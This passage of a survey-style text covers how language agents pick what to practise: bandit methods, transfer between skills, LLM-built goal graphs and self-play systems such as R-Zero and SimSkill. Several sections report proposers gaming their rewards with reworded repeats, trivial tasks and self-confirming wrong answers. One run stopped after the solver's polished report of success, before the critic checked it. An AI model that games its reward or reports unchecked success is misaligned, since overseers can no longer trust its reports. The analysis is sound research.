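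Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2025), in *Thompson Sampling-like Algorithms for Stochastic Rising Bandits*, return to payoffs at every step. They measure how long an agent needs to identify the best arm by counting the pulls until that arm's average payoff so far exceeds the average any other arm would reach over the whole horizon. In the four-hour example, A needs three hours. Their methods can begin by pulling every arm a fixed number of times, so that a slow-starting arm isn't dropped too early. They then use Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible payoff for each arm from the evidence so far and pulls the arm with the highest draw.

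### Testing comes out of the same budget

A bandit algorithm learns an arm's payoff by pulling it, so its exploration is also practice. If the agent practices writing for a trial block and then drops it, any competence it gained still counts in the final sum. Time spent on separate tests, $b_{\text{test}}$ in the objective, adds to competence only if it leads to a better allocation.

In the first month, the agent split 950 hours of practice evenly and gained 23 points in total, or about 2.4 points per 100 hours. The 800-attempt test of web research takes 133 hours. If the agent takes those hours evenly from practice, it loses at most about 3.2 points, because returns diminish and the last hours of practice add less than the average hour. The test is worth running only if the resulting change in allocation gains more than that over this month and any later months that use the result.

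Graves and colleagues divide each task's progress by the time needed to process it, so their bandit favours tasks with more progress per hour. An agent using this method should leave out testing time, since including it would penalise skills that are slow to test. If web research gains 3 points from 190 hours of practice and needs 133 hours of testing to measure the gain, counting the testing lowers its rate from 1.6 points per 100 hours to 0.9. The agent would then neglect web research even if its users needed it most. It would do better to test web research less often and accept a less certain estimate.

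Most language-model methods avoid separate tests by using results from training. Matiisen and colleagues considered testing every task after each step, but preferred to use training scores in reinforcement learning, where each attempt takes a lot of computation. Yang and colleagues use signals from calculations that training already performs, which adds less than 1% to the running time. Choosing problems within a skill can also take extra computation, as when a method attempts many problems, keeps those with mixed results and discards the rest. McKenzie and colleagues describe the usual alternative, which treats each problem as a bandit arm and predicts its usefulness before the model attempts it.

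The agent can use training results for its day-to-day choices, but they provide little information about skills it has left alone, so it can save its test hours for cases where a result could change the plan. In the second month, for instance, a small test of writing after one trial block might be more useful than another precise measurement of clarification, which will get many blocks whatever the measurement shows.

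## How much is progress on one skill worth to the others?

The allocation rules so far are mostly based only on how practice affects the skill being practised. But a language model uses the same weights for all its skills, so training on one also changes the others. This effect, called transfer, can help or harm the other skills.

Suppose the five-skill agent can spend its next block on code repair or on web research. A block of code repair would add 5 points to code repair and take 1 point each from web research and writing. A block of web research would add 3 points to web research and 1 point each to code repair and writing. An agent that follows learning progress would choose code repair, because 5 is more than 3. But if the three skills matter equally, web research is better, because it adds 5 points in total and code repair adds only 3.

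### When learning progress is enough

The three conditions from *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, by Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, were equal weights, no immediate effect on other skills and no effect on later learning.

Let $\Delta_j(i)$ be the expected change in competence at skill $j$ after one block of practice on skill $i$. If all three conditions hold, and the agent can estimate its next gains accurately, it should practise the skill $i$ with the largest $\Delta_i(i)$.

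Unequal weights change little. The agent multiplies each gain by the skill's weight and picks the largest $w_i\,\Delta_i(i)$.

If practice on one skill also affects the others immediately, the agent has to add up the weighted effects on every skill, $\sum_j w_j\,\Delta_j(i)$. With equal weights, this is the sum that favoured web research. If code repair instead had a weight of 0.6 and the other two skills 0.2 each, a block of code repair would be worth 2.6 and a block of web research 1.4, so code repair would be the better choice.

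If practice now also changes what later practice can gain, the agent must consider how its choice affects the rest of the budget. With $N$ blocks left, the best skill to practise now is

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \Big[\, w_i\,\Delta_i(i) \;+\; \sum_{j \ne i} w_j\,\Delta_j(i) \;+\; F(i) \Big],$$

$$F(i) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=2}^{N} \sum_j w_j\,\Delta^{(t)}_j(i_t) \;\Big|\; i_1 = i\Big].$$

The first term is the gain on the practised skill, and the second is the immediate effect on the other skills. $F(i)$ is the total gain the agent can expect from the remaining blocks if it practises $i$ now and chooses the best skill $i_t$ for each later block. The gains are indexed by $t$ because they change as the agent learns.

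Suppose a block of mathematics adds 1 point now, but raises the total gain from a later block of code repair from 3 points to 10. With one block left, web research is still the best choice because it adds 5 points. With two blocks left, mathematics followed by code repair adds 11 points, while two blocks of web research add 10 if the second block adds as much as the first. The best next step therefore depends on how much of the budget remains.

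In principle, the agent could find the best sequence by running its whole training many times with different choices. That would use far more than the budget it is trying to divide, so it needs estimates of the second and third terms that take less computation.

### Measuring transfer directly

The most direct way to estimate the second term is to train a separate copy of the model on each skill and test every copy on all the skills. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, did this with a 4-billion-parameter model and 5,000 problems from each of four subjects. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of practice added on each test:

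| Practised | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Practice in any subject improved mathematics, and logic problems helped almost as much as mathematics problems. Logic and puzzles each improved mainly through practice in that same subject. Practicing puzzles added 18.5 points to science, but practicing science added only 2.3 to puzzles.

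Some of these gains may not be transfer of reasoning. The model began at about 10% on the science test, where guessing among the four options would have scored 25%. It was probably failing to give its answers in the required form, which practice in any subject could fix. The researchers suggest that the model had already seen a lot of mathematics in earlier training, and that practice of any kind made this knowledge usable.

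Other experiments found that practice on one skill can harm another. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a small model in six social settings. Two kinds of price negotiation helped each other most, while practice in arranging calendars made the model worse at one of those kinds of negotiation and at job interviews. *Gym-V* (2026), which covers visual puzzles and games, suggests that this can happen because training teaches a default strategy that works in one setting but is wrong in another. For example, an agent that learns to answer every question immediately may get faster at mathematics but worse at asking for clarification.

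The agent can also use a table like this to choose the order in which it practises tasks. *Omni-Thinker* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a task reaches its full level when the model practises it, and that each later task then changes that level by a fixed proportion. The final result then depends only on how each later task affects each earlier one, so four training runs are enough to predict the outcome of all 24 orders of four tasks. The predicted best order was coding, mathematics, general questions and then creative writing, and it scored 6.2% higher on average than practising all four together. The researchers describe the fixed proportions as a toy approximation.

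Direct measurement is practical when there are few skills and the effects are large. In the example above, code repair lowered each of the other skills by 1 point. With 800 attempts per test, the standard error of a measured change in competence is 2.5 points, which is too large to detect that loss. Reducing the error to half a point would take about 20,000 attempts per test.

### Asking a language model which goals help which

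Pappalardo and colleagues tried to avoid these measurements by asking a language model. They trained a neural network with about 6 million parameters to play Craftax, a game of exploration, crafting and combat with a new map in every episode. The network had 256 goals, from holding one piece of wood to reaching the last of nine regions, and it earned a reward only when it achieved the goal it was practising.

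Before training began, the researchers gave the language model Gemini 3.7 Flash descriptions of the game, the learner and the goals, and asked it to list which goals would help with which others. They asked five times, with the goals in different orders. The strength $C(s,t)$ of a link from goal $s$ to goal $t$ is the share of the five answers that included it.

The links give each goal $m$ a downstream value, which estimates how much progress on it could help elsewhere:

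$$D(m) = \sum_{t \ne m} w_t \;\max_{\text{paths } m \to t} \;\prod_{(s,u)\,\in\,\text{path}} 0.3\,C(s,u).$$

For each other goal $t$, the method takes the strongest path of at most two links from $m$ to $t$. The factor of 0.3 makes longer paths count for less. Links to a goal that is already achieved at least 90% of the time count as zero, since the learner no longer needs help there.

For example, suppose that holding 64 pieces of wood is the only goal with any weight. All five answers link 32 pieces to 64, four of the five link 16 pieces to 32, and none link 16 directly to 64. The downstream value is then 0.3 for 32 pieces and 0.072 for 16. The method puts this value and the goal's own weight on a similar scale, adds them, and multiplies the sum by the square root of the goal's absolute learning progress. The learner therefore practises collecting smaller amounts while it is improving at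 them, even though they have no weight in the objective.

For goals with success rates of 5% or less, the method also estimates feasibility as roughly the learner's average success rate on one to three goals that the language model predicts the learner will achieve first. If the learner achieves one of two such goals 80% of the time and the other 40%, the estimate is 60%. The method allocates 10% of practice by feasibility and spreads another 10% evenly across goals.

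The researchers then gave all the weight to a single hard target and trained for about 1.5 billion steps. The table shows average success over five runs:

| Target | Plain absolute progress | With the language model's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the Dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Hold 64 pieces of wood | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |

On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, the two methods finished at similar levels, but the new method reached 50% success earlier in all five pairs of runs. A learner that practised only the target finished with no success on any of the four targets.

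Plain absolute progress was at a disadvantage because all the weight was on the target. Progress on other goals did not count, so the method could only choose at random until performance on the target improved. The researchers therefore ran it again with half the weight on the target and half spread over the other goals. It learned to defeat the skeleton sooner, but it did worse on the Dungeon and still failed on the wood and the furnace.

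Most of the improvement came from the downstream value. Methods without it had no success on the wood or the furnace by the end. Feasibility guidance made some improvements happen sooner but delayed progress on the furnace, and it did not consistently raise final success.

It is less clear how accurate the language model's links have to be. As a control, the researchers scrambled the graph's labels, so that the same pattern of links connected the wrong goals. This version kept some of the benefit. In its successful runs on the Dungeon and the furnace, the scrambled graph had by chance given a high value to a real prerequisite, such as getting a wooden pickaxe. A partly wrong graph may therefore be good enough if it includes the right prerequisite.

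Results also varied a lot between runs. Success on the Dungeon averaged 44, with a standard deviation of 27 points. The researchers had dropped two other candidate targets because no method succeeded at them in a trial run, so the method probably helps less often than the table suggests.

The gains were smaller when all 256 goals had equal weight. The method learned slightly faster than plain absolute progress at first, but the two finished at about the same level. The researchers then let the learner reuse its skills as subroutines. While pursuing one goal, it could switch for 32 steps to the behaviour it had learned for another. It then averaged a success rate of 31.3%, compared with 25.5% for plain absolute progress, and had at least some success on 41.3% of the goals, compared with 31.6%. Skills that help an agent learn others seem to be worth more if the agent can call on them later,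 which may favour agents that keep a library of routines.

### Comparing gradients

A language agent can also look for signs of transfer in its own training. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how a small change in each weight would change the model's loss, a measure of its error. A training step on domain $i$ changes the weights $\theta$ by $-\eta\,g_i$, where $g_i$ is that domain's gradient and $\eta$ is the step size. For a small step, the loss on another domain $j$ becomes approximately

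$$L_j(\theta - \eta\,g_i) \approx L_j(\theta) - \eta\,(g_i \cdot g_j).$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, $g_i \cdot g_j$ is positive, so practice on $i$ should also reduce the loss on $j$. If they point in opposing directions, practice on $i$ should make $j$ worse. This first-order estimate treats the loss as linear near the current weights.

Transfer-Aware Curriculum, the method of Yang and colleagues, uses this estimate in the bandit template from the previous section. It measures the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which keeps the sign of the product but ignores the gradients' size. A domain's transferability is its average cosine with the other domains, and the bandit's payoff is

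$$0.2 \times \text{learnability} + 0.8 \times \text{transferability},$$

after the method has rescaled both signals. To save computation, it uses only the gradients of the last four layers and compresses each into 4,096 numbers. It keeps a running average for each domain and compares the averages every two steps.

The researchers tested the method on six domains: mathematics, programming, logic, science, reading tables, and simulation, where the model predicts a program's input or output without running it. Each domain had 1,000 training problems. They compared it with random sampling, a fixed schedule that starts with mathematics, and a bandit that uses learnability alone. The table shows average accuracy across the domains:

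| Model and data | Random | Mathematics first | Learnability only | Transfer-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 31.8 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 29.2 | 29.7 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion, unbalanced data | 30.8 | not tested | 31.2 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 18.1 | not tested | 19.9 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 43.2 | not tested | 43.8 | 45.4 |

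On the two main models, the method beat the best alternative by 1.8 and 1.6 points. Its largest lead over learnability alone was 2.8 points, on Llama. The first three rows are each averages of three runs, but the last two each come from a single run. The gains are modest but consistent. However, all the models are small, and larger ones may behave differently.

To test unbalanced data, the researchers used 1,500 problems each for mathematics and science, 500 each for simulation and tables, and 1,000 each for the other two domains. Both bandits started by favouring the larger domains. The researchers expected the transfer signal to correct this once the larger domains stopped helping the rest. Under this moderate imbalance, the method using this signal still led learnability alone by 1.5 points, slightly less than its 1.8-point lead with balanced data.

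The methods differed most in how much practice they gave to science and tables. Science had the strongest learnability signal early on, and the learnability-only bandit soon spent about half of its practice on it. The transfer-aware bandit also increased practice on science for a while, then shifted it to tables, whose gradients agreed best with those of the other domains.

Mathematics and programming were the least transferable domains. Their gradients often opposed those of the other domains, and opposed each other most. In a separate measurement, practice on tables raised simulation accuracy by 14.6 points, while practice on mathematics raised it by only 5.0. The researchers attribute this to the models' earlier training, which already included so much mathematics and code that further practice mostly refined specialised abilities. Mathematics might transfer better in a model with less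 of that training.

The method gave mathematics less practice than random sampling did, yet Qwen scored 60.1% on the main mathematics test, against 59.6% with random sampling, and Llama scored 46.9% against 41.9%. The researchers think practice in the other domains improved general problem-solving in a way the gradients did not capture. This is plausible, but it means the signal is an incomplete measure of transfer, even though it led to better choices.

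One reason may be that $g_i \cdot g_j$ is the same in both directions, so a signal based on it cannot distinguish a skill that helps others from one that others help. In the four-subject experiment, mathematics gained at least 18 points from each of the other subjects, but science gained only 9 from mathematics.

### Harm that the estimates miss

Neither method fully accounts for negative transfer. The Craftax method leaves it out because the language model lists only helpful links. In the example at the start of this section, ignoring harm would put the value of a block of code repair and a block of web research at 5 points each, so the agent would have no reason to prefer web research.

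Transfer-Aware Curriculum detects opposing gradients, but it scores each domain relative to the others, with the worst near 0 and the best near 1. If every domain were harming the rest, the least harmful would still score near 1. Averaging the cosines can also hide harm to a single skill. A domain that helps four others and damages a fifth may still score highly, even if the fifth is the one users need most. An agent whose skills are weighted unequally would need to apply the same weights to the cosines.

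Which skills the agent includes also matters. Yang and colleagues tested only domains where a program can check the answers. If the five-skill agent excluded asking for clarification because that skill is hard to score, practice on the other four could weaken it without affecting any of their transfer scores. The agent would find out only from a separate test.

### Order and long horizons

How much practicing one skill harms another can also depend on the order of training. In *When Domains Interact*, a model trained only on science scored 38.3% on the science test. Further training on mathematics cut this to 25.4%. When mathematics came first, the science score was 40.8%, and the mathematics score was 83.3%, compared with 77.8% in the reverse order. With logic added, the average over the three subjects ranged from 56.3% in the worst order to 70.0% in the best.

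Mixing the three subjects throughout training gave the highest average, 71.9%. This seems to conflict with *Omni-Thinker*, where a well-chosen order beat mixed practice, but the two studies used different models and tasks, and *Omni-Thinker* included creative writing. Mixing looks safer for an agent that doesn't know the best order, since a bad order lowered performance in these experiments far more than a good one raised it.

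Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, explains why order is hard to predict from gradients alone. Let $\theta_{AB}$ be the weights after one training step on $A$ and then one on $B$, and $\theta_{BA}$ the weights after the reverse. Then

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2\,(H_B\,g_A - H_A\,g_B),$$

where the Hessian $H_A$ describes how the gradient of $A$ changes as the weights move. The gradients alone contribute the same total change in either order, so the difference comes from how the first step alters the second. Across four language models, a simpler rule based on gradient alignment picked the better order in 61% to 78% of cases, and Sweeney's formula raised this to between 82% and 92%.

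These predictions get worse with longer training. On one model with a billion parameters, a prediction made at the start was right 93% of the time for one step per domain, 82% for 20 steps and 65% for 50, where guessing would be right half the time. With AdamW, a widely used optimiser whose updates also depend on past gradients, accuracy was only 57% at 20 steps. Sweeney's experiments used text and preference data instead of reinforcement learning, and an agent planning a month of practice would have to predict over far more steps.

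Transfer-Aware Curriculum updates its estimates every two steps, so it doesn't rely on old predictions. But each estimate covers only the immediate effect of practice, so the method has no equivalent of $F(i)$. It would not select the block of mathematics that makes a later block of code repair worth 10 points.

The Craftax method is designed to account for later benefits, and in one test, counting more distant benefits slowed the learner at first but helped it by the end. When the researchers limited paths to a single link, the learner reached the Dungeon 12% of the time after a third of the training and 16% at the end. With paths of up to two links, it reached the Dungeon 2% of the time after a third of the training and 44% at the end.

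However, the downstream value does not depend on how much training remains, so a learner with one block left would still value a stepping stone that takes ten blocks to become useful. As with the skill that yields nothing for its first two hours, working on such a stepping stone is worthwhile only if the agent has time to finish. The agent could reduce the downstream value as its budget runs out, but to do that well it would need to know how long each later skill takes to learn, and the language model's graph does not include those estimates.

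## What changes when the agent invents its own tasks?

Every method so far starts from a list of skills or goals that people wrote. An autotelic agent, which sets and pursues its own goals, has no such list. The five-skill agent might notice that it keeps misreading scanned tables during web research and set itself exercises to practise reading them. Nobody had thought of reading scanned tables as a skill, so it has no weight, test or record of past progress.

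When an agent invents its own tasks, there is no limit to how many are possible, so it can't try each one a few times and compare the payoffs, as a bandit algorithm does. The weighted sum of competences no longer fully defines the objective, because it has no terms for skills that nobody has named. The agent's success rate also stops measuring its competence. An agent that makes its tasks harder as it improves may succeed half the time all year, but so could an agent that learns nothing and whose tasks stay the same.

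### The parts of an autotelic agent

Most systems that invent their own tasks have five parts. A proposer suggests tasks, and a filter discards those that are too easy, too hard or too much like earlier ones. A solver attempts the rest, a checker decides whether the solver succeeded, and a memory keeps the results.

None of these parts has to be a language model. In the grid worlds of *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, the proposer is a second agent that explores each world first and earns a reward for reaching situations that would be hard for the solver to reach. It can suggest only situations it has reached itself, so it rarely sets an impossible goal. A separate network, trained on the solver's recent results, predicts how hard each suggestion would be, and the filter picks at random among those of medium difficulty.

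A language model that generates tasks has no such safeguard, because it can propose any task it can describe. But it can use what people have written about which tasks are possible and which are worth doing.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, used the language model GPT-4 to suggest its tasks and, after each attempt, to judge whether it had succeeded. GPT-4 based its suggestions on a description of the agent's surroundings, its possessions, and its past successes and failures.

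In the same year, Cédric Colas and colleagues used a language model in LMA3, an agent that learned in a text-based kitchen. The model described what the agent had achieved in each episode, combined those achievements into harder goals, and judged whether later attempts met them.

OMNI, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues also published in 2023, addressed a weakness in using learning progress to choose tasks. An agent that can collect one log can learn to collect two, then three, making progress each time without learning anything worthwhile. OMNI therefore gives a language model the list of tasks the agent already does well and asks it which other tasks people would find interesting. The agent mainly practises the tasks the model picks that also show learning progress. OMNI chooses from a given set of tasks, but its 2024 successor, OMNI-EPIC, has the language model write new tasks as code, including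 the simulated world and the test for success. OMNI-EPIC also compares each new task with similar ones in an archive and rejects it if it adds nothing interesting.

In effect, the language model supplies the weights missing from the objective. But its judgement is only a stand-in, and "interesting" may be the wrong standard for an agent that serves users. For example, users may need the agent to read scanned tables every day, even though the task is dull.

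*SIMA 2* (2025) applies the same approach to an agent that plays 3D video games. The language model Gemini sets a task that the agent can probably achieve from its current situation. The games have no built-in test for most such tasks, so Gemini also scores the attempts, and the agent trains on the scored experience. The agent's scores rose with this training, but they show improvement only to the extent that Gemini judges the attempts accurately.

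### Self-play on invented problems

Other systems train language models only on problems that the models invent. This is called self-play, because copies of the same model write the problems and solve them.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a single model to both propose and solve tasks, with Python as the checker. Each task involves a short program, an input and an output, with one of the three hidden. The solver must predict the output, find an input that gives the stated output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. Before accepting a task, the system runs the program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ, which removes most tasks that depend on chance.

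If the solver succeeds in a share $\bar r$ of its attempts at a task, the proposer earns

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the solver attempts a task eight times, the task earns a reward of 0.875 when one attempt succeeds and 0.5 when four do. So the reward is higher for tasks the solver can barely do than for tasks it gets right half the time.

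For a 7-billion-parameter coding model, this training raised the average score on programming tests from 56.6 to 61.6 and on mathematics tests from 23.9 to 39.1. The mean of those two averages was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems from people, although some models trained on mathematics did better on the mathematics tests. The gain increased with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

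Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without the program that checks the answers. They start with two copies of a model, one to invent mathematics problems and one to solve them. The solver answers each problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the official one. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that match it, the proposer earns

$$r = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - 2\big|\hat p - \tfrac12\big| - \frac{|C|}{B}\Big).$$

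The first part is highest when half of the answers agree, just as the learnability score is highest when half of them are right. The last term penalizes repetition, where $|C|$ is the number of similarly worded problems in the batch, including this one, and $B$ is the batch size.

### One round with a proposer that aims for half

Suppose the five-skill agent practises mathematics this way, and its proposer comes up with five problems. The table leaves out the repetition penalty.

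| Problem | The solver's ten answers | $\hat p$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 17 × 24? | All are 408 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A counting problem slightly beyond the solver | Five are right, the rest all differ | 0.5 | 1 |
| A problem far beyond the solver | None appears more than twice | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| How many ways can four people split into two pairs? | Five are 3, four are 6, one is 12 | 0.5 | 1 |
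| A car drives out at 30 km/h and back at 60. What is its average speed? | Six are 45, four are 40 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

R-Zero's filter keeps problems on which three to seven of the ten answers agree, so it removes the first and third problems and keeps the second, which is the kind the method is meant to find.

The fourth problem is ambiguous. The answer is 3 if only the pairings matter and 6 if the order of the pairs matters too. The proposer gets as much reward for it as for the good counting problem, but the solver only learns to prefer one reading.

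In the fifth problem, the official answer of 45 km/h is wrong. The car spends twice as long on the way out as on the way back, so its average speed is 40 km/h. Training still makes 45 more likely, because most of the answers were 45. In the next round, perhaps nine of the ten answers are 45. The problem then drops out as too easy, and the rise in agreement looks like learning.

The proposer has no reason to avoid either kind of problem. It can also reuse the counting problem with different objects and numbers. In a batch of 100, ten versions with similar wording would each lose 0.1, but a version with new wording would lose only 0.01.

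### How often the answers are wrong

Huang and colleagues tracked a 4-billion-parameter model over four rounds. They judged whether the official answers were correct by comparing them with Gemini's.

| Round | Average mathematics score | Official answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% |

The gain of about 6.5 points by the third round is real, because the scores come from standard tests with known answers. About 2.4 points of it may not depend on training the proposer, since the model also improved by that much when it trained on problems from an untrained proposer.

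Surprisingly, the model still improved slightly in the third round, when about half of the official answers were wrong. A much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, got worse after the first round, even though 71% of its official answers had been correct. Huang and colleagues conclude that wrong answers are not the main cause of the decline, and suspect a loss of variety.

Performance was worse when the proposer and solver shared one set of weights. That version peaked after one round, and by the third only 33% of its official answers were correct. A model that sets its own problems may be too confident in its answers to them.

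### Repetition that the penalty misses

In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found strong evidence for the loss of variety. They had GPT-4o compare new problems from R-Zero with the most similar ones from earlier rounds. The share that repeated an old problem rose from 71% to 84% during training, even as the repetition penalty fell. By the fifth round, the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics score had dropped to 42.9, almost back to its starting level.

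The penalty missed this for two reasons. It compares problems only within one batch, so the proposer can repeat problems from earlier batches without being penalized. It also compares wording, so a puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits counts as different from one about the wheels of bicycles and cars, although the same pair of equations solves both.

Li and colleagues therefore keep a memory of past problems and penalise new ones that resemble them. To compare the problems' underlying methods, they have a language model turn each problem into a short program with neutral variable names, and then they measure how similar the programs are. They also mix some old problems into each round so that the solver doesn't forget them.

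With these changes, the score kept rising for five rounds, to 52.6. It reached 49.6 without the memory penalty, and 50.5 with the penalty but the old comparison of wording. The share of new problems that were repeats fell from 59% to 53%, which is still more than half. The method also needs problems that a program can represent, and writing or asking for clarification would be hard to represent that way.

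Their results also show why an agent can't judge its progress by its success on new tasks. At each round, the solver correctly answered between 47% and 51% of a sample of the latest problems, but its success on the first round's problems rose from 47.5% before training to 60.5% after the fifth round. An agent that invents its tasks therefore needs to keep some old ones for testing. It also needs tests from outside, because its old tasks may share its blind spots.

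### The reach of the checker

Python can check a program's output, and a majority vote can produce an answer to a mathematics problem, but neither can grade an essay. For such tasks, another language model, called a judge, usually grades the answers. Once the solver's answers are too good for the judge to tell apart, its grades give no useful guidance.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon et al., 2026) trains the judge along with the proposer and the solver. The judge learns from pairs of answers, one of which should be better because of how the system produced it. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer should be better than the proposer's, because only the solver has trained to answer. In the other, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks should be better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

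These assumptions do not always hold. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers, it preferred the assembled answer only 21% of the time in the first round, more than half the time from the fourth round, and about 70% to 80% of the time later. The solver's answer beat the proposer's in 88% of cases at first and about 66% later. Because one kind of pair becomes more reliable while the other becomes less so, they partly make up for each other's weaknesses.

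With a 4-billion-parameter model, J-Zero improved through all ten rounds, while R-Zero peaked in the second round of the same comparison. A version with a fixed judge kept up for three rounds and then levelled off:

| Average score | Before training | R-Zero | Fixed judge | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with checkable answers | 44.9 | 49.6 | 52.7 | 54.4 |
| Open-ended tasks | 9.6 | 12.7 | 16.4 | 20.8 |

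With a fixed judge, J-Zero keeps about two thirds of its lead over R-Zero on checkable tasks and just under half on open-ended ones. Training the judge further helped most on the open-ended tasks. Both versions started from a judge that other researchers had trained on preference data, so the system received outside information about what makes a good answer, even though it used no outside tasks.

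### Bringing in outside information

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that a closed loop eventually stops producing anything new to learn. They estimate how much a set of tasks can teach by training a model on it and adding up how much better the model predicts each piece of text after training than it did on first sight. Trivial tasks score low because the model predicts them well from the start, and random tasks score low because it never learns to predict them.

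In a small experiment with tasks like those in Absolute Zero, this quantity fluctuated over the rounds instead of rising. Liu and colleagues also note that Absolute Zero's proposer tends to drift towards trivial programs, such as one that returns its input unchanged. Such tasks earn the proposer nothing if the solver always gets them right. But Absolute Zero stores every valid task, rewarded or not, and shows the proposer some of them as examples, which may help trivial tasks persist.

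One response is to connect the loop to the outside world. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a proposer and solver that use a search engine, and *Agent0* (2025) rewards the proposer for tasks that make the solver uncertain and lead it to use tools. Access alone may not be enough, since Liu and colleagues report that Dr. Zero also peaked early and then declined. They recommend that the proposer look for new material based on what the solver gets wrong. This requires the agent to recognise what it doesn't know, which they call a hard problem in itself.

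### A curriculum in plain language

*SimSkill* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns to use SUMO, a program that simulates road traffic. The part that proposes tasks follows written instructions instead of a numerical reward. It looks for gaps in what the system can do and suggests tasks that are new, useful, varied and a manageable step beyond the system's current ability. One agent attempts each task, and a critic checks the results and sends back anything that falls short, for up to three attempts. The system then stores what it learned as written procedures, scripts and pages of facts, without changing the language model's weights.

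Over about 80 hours, SimSkill grew from 5 procedures and 10 pages of facts to 150 procedures and 153 pages. Because these counts don't measure capability, the researchers also tested it on two sets of 40 tasks it had not practised. The stored material raised the success rate by up to 25 percentage points, but it did not help every language model they tried.

A proposer can go wrong even when it has no reward to exploit, as one SimSkill task shows. SimSkill had nothing in memory about bicycle sharing and wrongly inferred that the simulator couldn't represent it. The solver reached a version of that conclusion three times, and the critic rejected it each time. SimSkill eventually stored a page on what the simulator can do, and for the rest of the session it checked the documentation before assuming that a feature was missing. It lost this rule when the session ended because it can't update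 its own instructions.

People wrote the criteria for choosing tasks, and they can read and correct everything SimSkill stores. The system also pauses for guidance after ten consecutive rounds that add nothing to its memory. This would catch a proposer that had run out of ideas, but probably not one that kept producing slight variations, if each added a little to memory.

Written instructions are also less reliable than ordinary program code. In early runs with a weaker language model, the system sometimes treated the solver's polished report of success as the end of the task and stopped before the critic had checked it. Liu and colleagues suggest a separate program that confirms every required step has happened and restarts the session if one is missing.

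## How well do language models choose what to improve?

SimSkill proposes tasks using criteria that people wrote. A language model could instead decide for itself what to practise by reasoning about its past results and remaining time, and could consider things a formula leaves out, such as why an attempt failed. But researchers mostly test language models on tasks that someone else has set, so there is little evidence about how well they choose what to practise.

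### Six potions and a surprise test

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with the 175 students who had played the potion game in the study of latent learning progress. On each turn, the player picks one of six potions, chooses two or four ingredients in order, and finds out whether the recipe is right. After two compulsory attempts at each potion, the player has 144 turns to spend on any of them. An unannounced test follows, with four attempts at each potion and no feedback.

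The students earned nothing extra for learning the recipes, so any effort to learn them came mostly from interest. Each model played a text version 50 times, with a record of all earlier turns in the prompt. One of the models, Centaur, had special training on psychology experiments to make it imitate people.

| Player | Correct while learning | Correct at the test | Repeated the last potion | Chose a two-ingredient potion |
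|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 62% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 63% |

People tended to work out the recipes gradually and then rehearse them in turn. GPT-5 and Qwen3 usually found one easy recipe and kept making it. Both models had a median test score of 17%, which is the score of a player who knows exactly one of the six recipes.

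Claude Sonnet 4.5 was just as repetitive but rarely succeeded. In every run, the potion it chose most often was the first on the list, whether that potion was easy or hard. When the task used acrobatic moves instead of potions but kept the same structure, the model got 45% right while learning and 36% on the test. The wording of a task can therefore change how well a model uses its attempts.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, learning nearly every recipe in nearly every run. It repeated potions and chose easy ones about as often as people did. Molinaro and colleagues tested whether models behave like people, so they count Gemini's high scores as a difference too. For an agent with a limited budget, how much it has learned by the end matters more than whether it behaves like a person.

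Asking the models to reason step by step helped only a little. GPT-5's test score rose from 22% to 32% and Qwen3's from 19% to 38%, both still far below people's scores. GPT-5 also got 99% right while learning, because it settled on one recipe even more consistently. Telling the models to act like the students in the original study barely changed either model's test score.

### Was it a mistake to repeat one potion?

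The prompt describes a game about making potions and doesn't tell the models that there will be a test. A player who only wants to fill flasks should keep using a recipe that works. As in the improving-bandits problem, the best choice depends on whether success counts at every step or only at the end. GPT-5 did very well by the first standard and badly by the second.

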